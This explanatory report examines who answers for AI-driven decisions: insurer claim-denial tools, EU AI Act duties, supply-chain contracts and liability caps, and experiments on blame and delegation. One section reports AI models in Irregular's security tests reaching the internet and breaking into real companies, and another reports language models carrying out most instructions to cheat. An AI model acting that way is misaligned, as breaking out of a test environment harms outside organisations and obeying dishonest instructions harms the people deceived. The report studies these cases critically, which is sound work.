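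By August 2026 the two sides were still collecting evidence. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one plaintiff. The remaining two hope to represent a class of patients, which the court has not yet certified. Another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), of 24 August, records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that its witnesses would testify only once for this case and a similar one in Connecticut.

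The suit over nH Predict, a tool used by the insurer UnitedHealth, is more about whether employees had the authority to overrule the tool than whether they had time to review its output. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The estates of two patients, which sued in Minnesota in November 2023, allege that the company used the estimates to stop paying too early and disciplined employees who departed from them. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides its staff and does not decide coverage. The plaintiffs also allege that about 90 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, but very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let two based on the insurance contract proceed.

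### What the AI Act requires

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act tries to make human oversight more than a signature for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 mainly requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it is going wrong, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

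Under Article 26, a deployer must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It also has to monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it has reason to think that the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. (The section on tracing covers the duty to keep logs.)

These duties address several of the failures described above. An employer who disciplined staff for departing from a tool's estimate would struggle to argue that those staff had authority. But neither article sets a minimum time for each case, so a doctor given 72 seconds per case would have to argue that "support" includes time. Neither article protects an approver from dismissal for overruling the system too often. They also do not require a person to approve every decision, although in most uses of remote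 biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

It is also unclear whether the Act would cover the insurer. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but does not mention a private insurer's decisions on claims.

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to take effect in August 2026. Amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, now take effect on 2 August 2028.

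### What an approver needs

It seems fair to hold an approver responsible for a decision only if she had the time to examine it, the information to judge it, the authority to refuse it and some protection if she did. An organisation can supply three of these and still get a signature that doesn't reflect a real judgment. The pilots of Flight 447 had full authority over the aircraft, but it gave them misleading information. Vasquez formally had the time, since she could have taken the wheel at any moment, but people are bad at staying alert for hours beside a machine that rarely needs help, and nobody checked whether a person could do the job.

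The insurer could give its doctor enough time by hiring nine more doctors or by sending her only 40 claims a day. It could also follow Romanchuk and Bondar's suggestion and make her responsible for the tool instead of for each refusal. If she reads 40 randomly chosen refusals a day, then at the 6 per cent error rate assumed earlier she will catch only two or three of the day's 24 mistakes, so she cannot honestly sign for every patient. But in a five-day week she will read 200 refusals and find about 12 mistakes, enough to estimate how often the tool is wrong and perhaps to see which kinds of patients it wrongly refuses. This is useful only if she has the power to have the cut-off changed or the tool switched off, and the insurer still needs a quick appeal for patients whose claims she never saw.

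An outsider can check some of this by asking the insurer, which should know how often its approvers overrule the tool and what happened to those who did so most. A rate near zero could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is reading the claims. To find out which, the insurer could mix some claims it knows the tool has marked wrongly into the doctor's queue and count how many the doctor catches.

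The doctor bears some responsibility under the present arrangement. She knows that she has not read most of the claims, so if the letter states that a doctor has reviewed the patient's case, she is signing something she knows to be untrue. She can fairly be blamed for that, more or less severely depending on what she would have risked by refusing, but not for failing to notice that a hospital letter was missing from a file she had no time to open.

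Holding the insurer's doctor responsible for her part would not excuse the people above her. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) describes how, in German hospitals, a patient can sue the treating doctor personally for malpractice, while the head physician is legally responsible for the department and the management for its staff and equipment. Under the same division, the insurer's doctor would answer for the claims she read, and the claims director would answer for the 360 the doctor could not read.

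## How contracts and suppliers move responsibility between companies

The insurer's claims director may reply that he only bought the scoring tool, and that its supplier should answer for its mistakes. The supplier may say the same about the language model inside the tool. Suppose the supplier rents that model from a developer, runs the tool on a cloud company's computers and has paid a testing firm to evaluate it. Five companies then contributed to the refusal of the patient's claim, and the patient has a contract only with the insurer.

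### What each company can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "algorithmic supply chain" for an arrangement in which several organisations help to produce, deploy and use an AI technology. In the older software projects that Nissenbaum described, a vendor assembled other people's components into one product, whereas in a supply chain each company keeps control of its own part and provides it as a service. For example, a university may buy exam-monitoring software that sends students' pictures to Amazon's facial recognition service and acts on the results. If the service recognises some groups badly, the monitoring software will too, and its maker may not find out until something goes visibly wrong.

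A company generally knows the firms it deals with and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little about the rest of its chain. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. Often, no company knows enough about both a model's training and its use to assess the risk. For example, the insurer's developer might know that its model misreads handwritten letters, while the insurer knows that small hospitals still write them. Anyone who knew both facts could predict which patients the insurer will wrongly refuse.

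Some of this ignorance is unavoidable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that a risk can arise from how several suppliers' technologies interact, and may not appear until someone uses the finished system. In that case, no supplier can disclose the risk beforehand.

Companies set other limits on what they can see by contract. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic generally does not see the inputs and outputs of customers who use its models through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms. A patient might well prefer that, since his medical records could be among them. But Anthropic can designate certain models as "Covered Models", and customers who use those agree that it may keep and review their data for safety. Contracts also limit what customers can learn. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid them to reverse engineer the service, which rules out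 one way for the insurer's supplier to study the model.

Cobbe and colleagues support their account with examples and legal analysis, but they do not measure how often companies lack the information they need. Interviews with people who work in these chains show more directly how dividing the work affects their sense of responsibility.

### "I didn't make the gun"

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, universities and open-source projects. They readily agreed that AI could cause harm, but almost always thought someone elsewhere should deal with it.

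People who developed general methods thought their work was too far from any particular use for them to be responsible for it. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels, and said, "I didn't make the gun." An engineer who had built a translation demonstration from open-source parts did not take full responsibility for the parts, and thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". The people closest to the users passed responsibility on too. A technical lead at a firm that built virtual reality software for defence clients said that program managers dealt with the clients, so he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

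Widder and Nafus trace this attitude largely to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work. Large systems would be hard to build without it, but it also gives each engineer a respectable professional reason not to ask what happens outside her part. Some participants gave more ordinary reasons. One said nobody above him had told him to spend time on responsible AI. Another knew all his clients but expected to lose track of what they did once he had 10,000.

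A client asked one engineer's team for "object tracking". When she looked at the training videos, she saw garment workers who started at six in the morning and finished at nine at night, and she realised that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person who inspected the videos, so the harm might have gone unnoticed if the work had been divided differently.

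The sample is small, and Widder and Nafus found some of the participants through their own contacts. The interviews show what people believed about their responsibility, which may differ from what a court or a philosopher would conclude. Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he believed was a fact, not making excuses. If they are right, a supply chain can leave a harmed person with nobody to turn to even if no engineer is hiding anything. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another part of the chain. The companies' lawyers, however, deliberately decide who will pay.

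### What the customer agrees to

Suppose the insurer's supplier rents its model under Anthropic's commercial terms, as they stood in November 2026. The supplier accepts responsibility for evaluating whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, including deciding where a person should review them. It must also warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. The supplier can put the same duty into its contract with the insurer. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements in which a vendor binds its own customer to Anthropic's terms and repeats the warning. The duty to check ends up with the doctor, who has 72 seconds for each claim.

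Anthropic also provides its services and their outputs "as is", and does not promise that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. Most open-source licences contain a similar disclaimer. The MIT licence, one of the most widely used, provides software "as is" and excludes its authors' liability for any claim. That seems fair to programmers who earn nothing from the software and don't know who uses it. But a company that sells a product built from free software can't assume that the programmers tested it for that purpose.

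The contract also caps liability. Neither Anthropic nor its customer owes the other more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither owes anything for lost profits or other indirect losses. The cap covers negligence, and it applies even if the company knew the loss was possible. For trial versions, which Anthropic calls beta services, Anthropic owes at most those fees or $1,000, whichever is less.

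ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a similar clause from Cohere, another developer of language models. The clause also excludes indirect losses and limits each side's liability to 12 months of fees, but it counts fees "paid or payable". A Cohere customer that had not yet paid its latest bills would therefore have a slightly higher limit than an Anthropic customer in the same position.

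These caps can leave most of the cost with a company that did not cause the loss. Suppose a fault in the model leads to wrongful refusals, and the insurer has to pay its patients $5 million. In the past year the insurer paid the supplier $200,000, and the supplier paid the developer $30,000. If both contracts cap liability at the past year's fees, the insurer can recover at most $200,000 from the supplier, which can recover at most $30,000 from the developer. If each recovers the maximum, the insurer bears $4.8 million, the supplier $170,000 and the developer $30,000, or 0.6 per cent of the total. The developer might owe even less, because it never promised that the model would be accurate.

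An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs if an outsider sues. Anthropic indemnifies paying customers against claims that their permitted use of its services, or the outputs, infringes intellectual property, but not against claims that outputs are wrong or discriminatory. Customers in turn promise to defend Anthropic against claims over data they supplied or uses that Anthropic prohibits. The liability cap does not apply to either promise, so Anthropic takes on a potentially large copyright risk but very little of the risk of error.

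This division is partly reasonable, because only the developer knows what it trained the model on and only the customer knows whether it is using the outputs to write advertisements or to refuse medical care. By the same reasoning, the developer should bear more of the cost of faults that only it could have found, but the 12-month cap has no exception for them.

The customer must also follow Anthropic's usage policy. If it doesn't, it has to pay for any resulting lawsuit against Anthropic, and Anthropic may suspend its access without owing it anything. Nissenbaum described companies that own software without being liable for it. Cobbe and colleagues think terms like Anthropic's go further, because a company that provides software as a service also keeps running it and can change or withdraw it at any time.

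Some providers use blunter wording. According to ConductAtlas, customers of Replit, a platform for writing software, are "solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy and appropriateness" of what its AI produces. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents now makes business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. The second clause is wider because it makes customers responsible for the mistake itself, even one that no check would have caught, rather than only for checking. Anthropic's terms don't contain the phrase, but their disclaimer and cap have much the same financial effect.

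### People who signed nothing

A contract generally binds only the parties to it. If the law gives the patient a claim against the developer, a clause that the developer's customer accepted does not defeat that claim or cap it at 12 months of the customer's fees. After compensating the patient, the developer may be able to use the clause to recover the money from a customer that broke the usage policy, provided the customer can pay.

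The patient still has to persuade a court that the developer or supplier owed him a duty, which may be difficult (see the section on compensation claims). Dickinson Wright mentions *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a job applicant go ahead with a claim that a supplier of hiring software could be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. The court has not found that the supplier discriminated, but the applicant could pursue it as well as the employer.

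European data protection law follows a similar principle. It places most duties on the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a "processor" that follows the controller's instructions. According to Cobbe and colleagues, AI providers tend to describe themselves in their terms as processors, even where they use customers' data to improve their own services. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently looked at who actually has control, whatever the contract says, but this helps only once someone brings a case or opens an investigation.

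Liability clauses can still harm the patient indirectly. If he sues a small company that cannot recover its losses from its suppliers, the company may go bankrupt before paying him. Anthropic and its customers must also settle disputes by arbitration, which is usually private, so evidence about what went wrong with a model may never become public. The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the US Senate, would restrict unfair liability limits in contracts between AI companies (see the section on compensation claims).

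In a "solely responsible" clause, the two companies agree on who will bear certain costs. The clause doesn't change who set the cut-off or who owes the patient an explanation. It doesn't conceal responsibility from the people who signed it, since they can read it. But the insurer would be concealing its responsibility from the patient if it cited the contract and told him to take his complaint to the supplier.

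AI agents can also affect people who have no contract with anyone in the chain. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. In each successive setting, more of the controls lie outside the organisation that deployed the agents. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had reached the open internet by accident.

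### The breaches during Irregular's tests

Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It gives a model a fictional target, in an environment that is supposed to be separate from the internet. In tests for four developers, the environment was connected, and the models broke into real organisations. (OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in a separate incident, which the section on companies and executives covers.)

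| Developer | When the breaches became public | The developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | A "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A "misconfiguration", and a fictional target with the same name as a real website |
| Meta | 5 August | A "misconfiguration by Irregular" |
| Google | September, after questions from *The Wall Street Journal* | A fictional target with the same name as a real company, in an environment left online by mistake |

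Meta most plainly blamed its contractor, Irregular. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta said Irregular's error had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet", and that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular told reporters that Meta's case involved the same problem with the test environment as Anthropic's, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment. In a statement quoted in Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*, Irregular said that "all known issues on our end" had been fixed.

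Meta's statement may be accurate and still leave out part of the cause. The model could not have reached a real company without the internet connection, but it also could not have broken in unless Meta had built a model able to do so and had that ability tested. Meta chose Irregular to do the testing, and could have asked how the firm kept its environment offline or checked for itself.

Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that the breaches happened in May. The model guessed a password in one case and used login details from public online repositories in the other two. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, which suggests that for about two months nobody at Google had noticed them in the records of its own model's tests.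 A developer could find such breaches by checking those records. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that Anthropic identified its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

Google saw no sign of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), because the model stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. That is some reassurance, but the model stopped only after it had broken in. Google also saw no need to tell the public, since the companies had suffered no harm. That is hard to assess, because Google did not name the companies, so outsiders could not ask them whether they agreed. Google did tell the companies, and it says it informed the federal authorities.

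Outsiders could confirm very little of this. Irregular and its clients agree that the test environment had an internet connection it shouldn't have had. Their agreement is some evidence, but they all have an interest in describing the incidents as errors in a test set-up. Meta did not name its victim either. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, cites a report by The Information that Meta's model also changed the other company's internal system. The statements she quotes from Meta and Irregular don't mention this. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. The contracts between the developers and Irregular would show who had to check that the environment was offline, but the press reports don't quote them.

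So some people could answer for the breaches, and none of the developers claimed otherwise. But outsiders had difficulty finding out what each company had done. Google's public silence until journalists asked comes closer to concealment, though it did notify the victims and the authorities, which counts against that reading. The victims had signed nothing with Irregular that covered the tests, so no cap or disclaimer in its contracts could limit their claims.

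### Article 25 of the AI Act

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its provider, and Article 25 determines when those duties move to another company. A deployer, importer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the companies may divide the duties differently by contract.
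- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The third case matters most for general-purpose systems. An employer that buys an ordinary chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants takes on a provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment that the system complies with the Act. The company that sold the chatbot is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate closely with the employer and provide the necessary information, along with the technical access and help that the employer can reasonably expect.

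The seller owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a line in its usage policy could release it from the duty. The exemption is defensible, since the employer broke a rule it had accepted. But the rejected applicant then faces a provider that knows almost nothing about how its system works, while the company that does know has no duty under this article to explain it.

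Cobbe and colleagues raised a similar objection to the Act while it was still a proposal. They argued that companies far removed from a model's training would become responsible for training requirements they could not meet, and that some would pretend to meet them. The duty to cooperate partly addresses this objection, but only if the seller permitted the use.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process used in or built into the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who make tools or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose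 models to document what their models can and cannot do for companies that build on them, so a small firm doesn't have to negotiate for this information. Many open-source models are exempt from this requirement.

These rules narrow the information gap between neighbouring companies. For high-risk systems, a supplier can't disclaim all responsibility while sharing no information. But a large supplier may draft the written agreement as a standard form, and the Act protects trade secrets. The agreement also covers only the provider's direct suppliers, so a fault that began two steps further back can still lie beyond the accountability horizon.

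Article 25 doesn't cover who must compensate whom, so the caps and indemnities remain. It also doesn't give the person affected a right to see what the companies told one another. It would not have settled the dispute about Irregular, because a firm that tests a general-purpose model's hacking skills isn't supplying a part for a high-risk system. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but the reports go to the authorities, not to the public.

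Article 25 applies on the postponed timetable for high-risk systems, and it may never cover the insurer's decisions on claims. The insurer's contract with the supplier would then mostly determine what the supplier must tell it, and the insurer could have asked for more before signing.

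## Experiments on blame and delegation to machines

Hiding behind a system helps an organisation only if people then blame it less. After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers noticed that Lufthansa, its biggest competitor, was charging much more for flights within Germany. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's Federal Cartel Office, said that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether he was right, building on earlier experiments in which people delegated to one another.

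### Delegating an unfair choice to a person

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested Machiavelli's advice that princes leave unpopular measures to others. In their experiment, students in Zurich formed groups of four and divided 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One player, the dictator, could either give everyone 5 points or take 9, give 9 to a second player and leave 1 for each of two receivers. He could also delegate the choice between these two divisions to the second player, his deputy, who could not refuse. Afterwards one receiver could spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players. Bartling and Fischbacher used these deductions to measure whom the receivers held responsible.

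In the main version, with 144 students, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a dictator who chose the unfair division himself. If he delegated and his deputy chose it, they took only 1.31 points from him and 3.96 from the deputy. Delegating spared him about 70 per cent of the punishment. Many dictators seem to have expected this, since 56 per cent delegated, compared with 17 per cent in a version without punishment. A dictator who delegated could expect 5.93 points after deductions, about a point more than if he chose either division himself.

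In another version, the dictator could leave the decision to a die roll, which produced the unfair division 40 per cent of the time. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from him, compared with 4.64 when he chose that division himself. Using the die reduced his punishment, but by much less than using a deputy did.

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a way to calculate each player's responsibility. A player is responsible to the extent that his move made the unfair division more likely. Suppose that a share α of dictators choose the unfair division, a share δ delegate, and a share β of deputies then choose the unfair division. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair division is α + δβ. It becomes β once the dictator delegates, and 1 once the deputy chooses the unfair division. If delegating raised the probability, the dictator's share of the responsibility is

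(β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ)

and the deputy has the rest. In the main version α was 17 per cent, δ was 56 per cent and β was 40 per cent. Delegating therefore raised the probability only from 39 to 40 per cent, and the deputy raised it from 40 to 100, so the dictator's share is about 2 per cent. The receivers judged him more harshly, and about a quarter of the points they took from the two players came from him. They may have expected deputies to be greedier than they were. Or they may have thought, quite reasonably, that he could have guaranteed a fair division and didn't. Even so, Bartling and Fischbacher found that their measure explained punishment across the versions better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions.

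The formula also applies to the department chair who passes off her own decision as a committee's. She knows how the members will vote, so β is 1 and she bears all of the responsibility.

Someone who delegates may be able to shift blame even to a person with no real choice. Feier and colleagues cite two experiments that show this, one by Hill, in which the deputy was effectively powerless, and one by Oexl and Grossman, in which delegating ruled out any fair outcome. The insurer's doctor might therefore be blamed even without a real choice.

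### Rewarding people who used a machine

Feier and colleagues ran their experiment at a German university in 2019, with 149 participants. Each solved ten visual puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would count towards another participant's pay. The agent was a person for 76 of them and, for the other 73, a program set to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake then said how much to add to or take from the decision-maker's pay, up to €4 either way, for each possible case.

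When the answer was wrong, participants on average still gave the decision-maker a small reward:

| Agent available | Decision-maker used own answer | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| A program | €0.85 | €1.30 |

People gained 45 cents by using the program, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.041), and 10 cents by using a person, which is not significant. When the answer was right, delegating made no significant difference with either agent. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person, and that Mundt may have been wrong.

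The evidence for that comparison is weak. Feier and colleagues tested each row separately and found a significant effect in only one, which does not prove that the two effects differ. Their published figures imply a gap of about 35 cents between the effects, with a standard error of about 27 cents, so chance could easily have produced it. They call the study exploratory and say that other researchers need to replicate it.

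Participants did not seem to expect this leniency. About 56 per cent delegated to the program and 46 per cent to the person, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who thought they had made many mistakes were the most likely to delegate, which suggests that they were trying to help the person who would be paid. But participants made the decision only once. In a ten-round version of the Zurich game, dictators delegated 53 per cent of the time in the first five rounds and 66 per cent in the last five, while the receivers became no stricter with them. People who use machines at work every day could also learn that others are lenient when they delegate.

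### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how delegation affects the honesty of the person delegating. In their first study, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned a cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totalled 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program do it, and the researchers varied how participants instructed the program.

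| How the participant reported | What she had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Type in each roll | 95% |
| Through rules | Tell the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Through examples | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of past reports to train it on | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

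In a second study, with 801 participants, the results were almost the same among people who chose to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think people find dishonesty easier the less exactly they have to spell it out. Telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a one is an order to lie, but someone who turns the dial towards profit can tell herself that she only set a goal.

The 15 per cent counted as honest includes only participants who turned the dial all the way to accuracy. Köbis and colleagues classed anyone who stopped one notch short as a partial cheat. The main result held when they repeated the study with different labels on the dial and when they analysed the reported rolls directly. A more serious limitation is that nobody used the dial to instruct a person, so the effect may come from vague instructions rather than from machines.

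The third study by Köbis and colleagues supports that reading. The 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI agent. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, with no significant difference between those for people and those for machines. In a fourth study, participants had to declare income that was taxed at 35 per cent, with the tax going to the Red Cross. On average, they told the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and the person 85.0 per cent, a small but significant difference.

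The agents differed much more in how they responded. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, people carried out 42 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions in the die game, and the language model GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. In the tax game, people carried out 26 per cent and GPT-4 carried out 61 per cent. People who refused gave up a bonus.

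Three other models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also mostly complied with requests to cheat in the die game. A general reminder about fairness and integrity usually failed to stop them. Of the warnings Köbis and colleagues tested, an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's message, worked best. To write such bans, a company would have to foresee each kind of dishonesty. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

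If the insurer's claims director wanted to save money by denying valid claims, he could lower the tool's cut-off to meet a savings target, without having to write a dishonest order that a claims officer might refuse.

People can also use AI advice as an excuse. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), participants lied more about die rolls after reading dishonest advice from GPT-2, an early language model, even when they knew a machine had written it. Advice to be honest made no difference. The paper suggests that people may use an AI adviser as a scapegoat, which is plausible, but the experiment measured lying, not blame.

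### Sharing a mistake with an AI colleague

The experiments so far suggest that a machine makes it easier to avoid blame or a bad conscience. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found what looks like the opposite. In four online studies, 1,801 people read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. The bank found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but participants were not told which of the two had made it. They divided the responsibility on a slider, with higher numbers assigning more of it to the employee. Some imagined being the employee, and others judged someone else.

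| Study | Participants | Whose responsibility | Partner was a person | Partner was an AI | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | One's own | 41 | 48 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in all | Someone else's | 51 | 65 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | Someone else's | 54 | 65 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | One's own | 48 | 59 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 in all | Someone else's | 55 | 64 | 0.40 |
| 4 | | One's own | 45 | 56 | 0.46 |

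The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The difference was in the same direction every time, including when participants had to take the responsibility themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies (publish their analysis plan in advance), but they have made their data public.

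The researchers think people see an AI system as having little autonomy, and so look to the employee as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In the second study, having an AI partner raised the employee's responsibility by 12 points, and perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of them. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to fit. A third study found no sign that people took more responsibility because AI threatened their sense of worth.

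The slider divided responsibility only within the team, so participants could not assign any to the manager who paired the employee with the AI system or to the firm that built it. Moving the slider towards the employee therefore shows only that participants thought the AI system deserved less responsibility than a colleague would, not that the employee deserved more than the bank. Participants also disagreed more about the AI pairs. In the second study, when the harm was serious, their answers varied about twice as much for AI pairs as for pairs of people, whom most participants treated as roughly equally responsible.

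People who think they are responsible for working with AI may still not check its work more carefully. Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues asked 1,261 managers, directors and executives to review documents with planted errors, according to SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026). Some believed the documents came from an AI tool, some from an AI team member called Alex-3, and others from a human colleague. The label made little difference overall, but managers whose companies already treat AI as an employee checked the AI team member's work 16 per cent less than the tool's. This finding is less reliable because it appears only in part of the sample, and the researchers counted only 813 of the responses as reliable.

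### Do the findings conflict?

Feier and colleagues found that people judged someone who had handed a whole task to a machine less harshly than someone who had done it herself. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held an employee who worked with a machine more responsible than one who worked with a human partner. These findings are compatible because the comparisons differ, and the employee in Nyilasy's experiment was still doing the job. Someone might think that a manager who uses a reliable program has been sensible, and that an employee who works beside one should have caught its mistake.

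In the insurer's case, the first finding would mean less blame for the claims director, who handed the task over, and the second would mean more blame for the doctor, who works beside the tool. If both held at once, the patient would blame the director too little and the doctor too much, making the doctor a moral crumple zone although nobody intended it. This is a guess, because none of these experiments included both a manager who chose a machine and an employee who had to approve its output.

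The Zurich and German results are harder to reconcile. In Zurich, dictators avoided more punishment by delegating to a person than to a die, whereas in Germany, only delegating to the program seemed to help. One explanation is that the games involved different kinds of wrong. A Zurich deputy who kept 9 points made a greedy choice, and receivers could punish him for it. In Germany, a human agent who got a puzzle wrong made an honest mistake, and participants could reward or punish only the person who relied on her. So a person may draw blame away from the delegator by behaving badly, and a machine may do so by failing in a way that seems to be nobody's fault. The German difference could also be due to chance.

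How people judge themselves may also differ from how they behave. Nyilasy's participants accepted more responsibility for an imagined mistake, but they had nothing to lose by doing so. Köbis's participants could earn money by cheating, and most of those who used the dial cheated. Köbis and colleagues also asked about moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so it's uncertain whether people who cheat through a machine feel less guilty. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a similar mismatch among people asked about self-driving cars. They generally accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong.

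All of this evidence comes from settings much simpler than an insurer's. Köbis's participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the die, and people might behave better or worse for a bonus of thousands of dollars. The Zurich and German participants were mostly students who knew they were in an experiment. Köbis and Nyilasy recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and Nyilasy's participants only read short invented stories. Nobody had lost medical treatment, and nobody who was blamed had a lawyer or a press office. The experiments also measure whom people blame, and people can blame the wrong person.

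### What business leaders say

In October 2026 researchers at the Wharton School, with the consultancy GBK Collective, published their fourth yearly survey on AI in business, Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report*. They asked more than 1,000 managers, executives and owners who should answer for a serious mistake by an AI agent. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter named the employee using the agent, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. About 10 per cent named the supplier, and about 10 per cent were unsure.

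Most of these leaders had an answer, but they did not agree. In Bovens's terms, those who named the employee favour individual accountability, and those who named her manager are closer to the hierarchical kind. Entrepreneur reports no answers naming the executive who decided to use AI. Several people can be responsible for the same mistake, so the shares would mean less if respondents could pick only one.

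Entrepreneur repeats a story that Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, told Bloomberg. An employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions led the system to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee may have written the faulty instruction, but somebody else presumably let the system send emails that nobody had read, and somebody could have limited how many it sent. The survey's respondents might each have blamed a different person, and all been partly right.

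Companies could settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong, but many apparently haven't tried. Jeremy Korst, a partner at GBK Collective and co-author of the Wharton study, said that when he asks senior leaders about this, they most often answer that they have never thought about it. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, includes his remark and reports that 48 per cent of the managers in the survey let AI do work but require a person to approve it first. Another 17 per cent let it act on its own with monitoring or spot checks, and the other 35 per cent use it only for suggestions and drafts.

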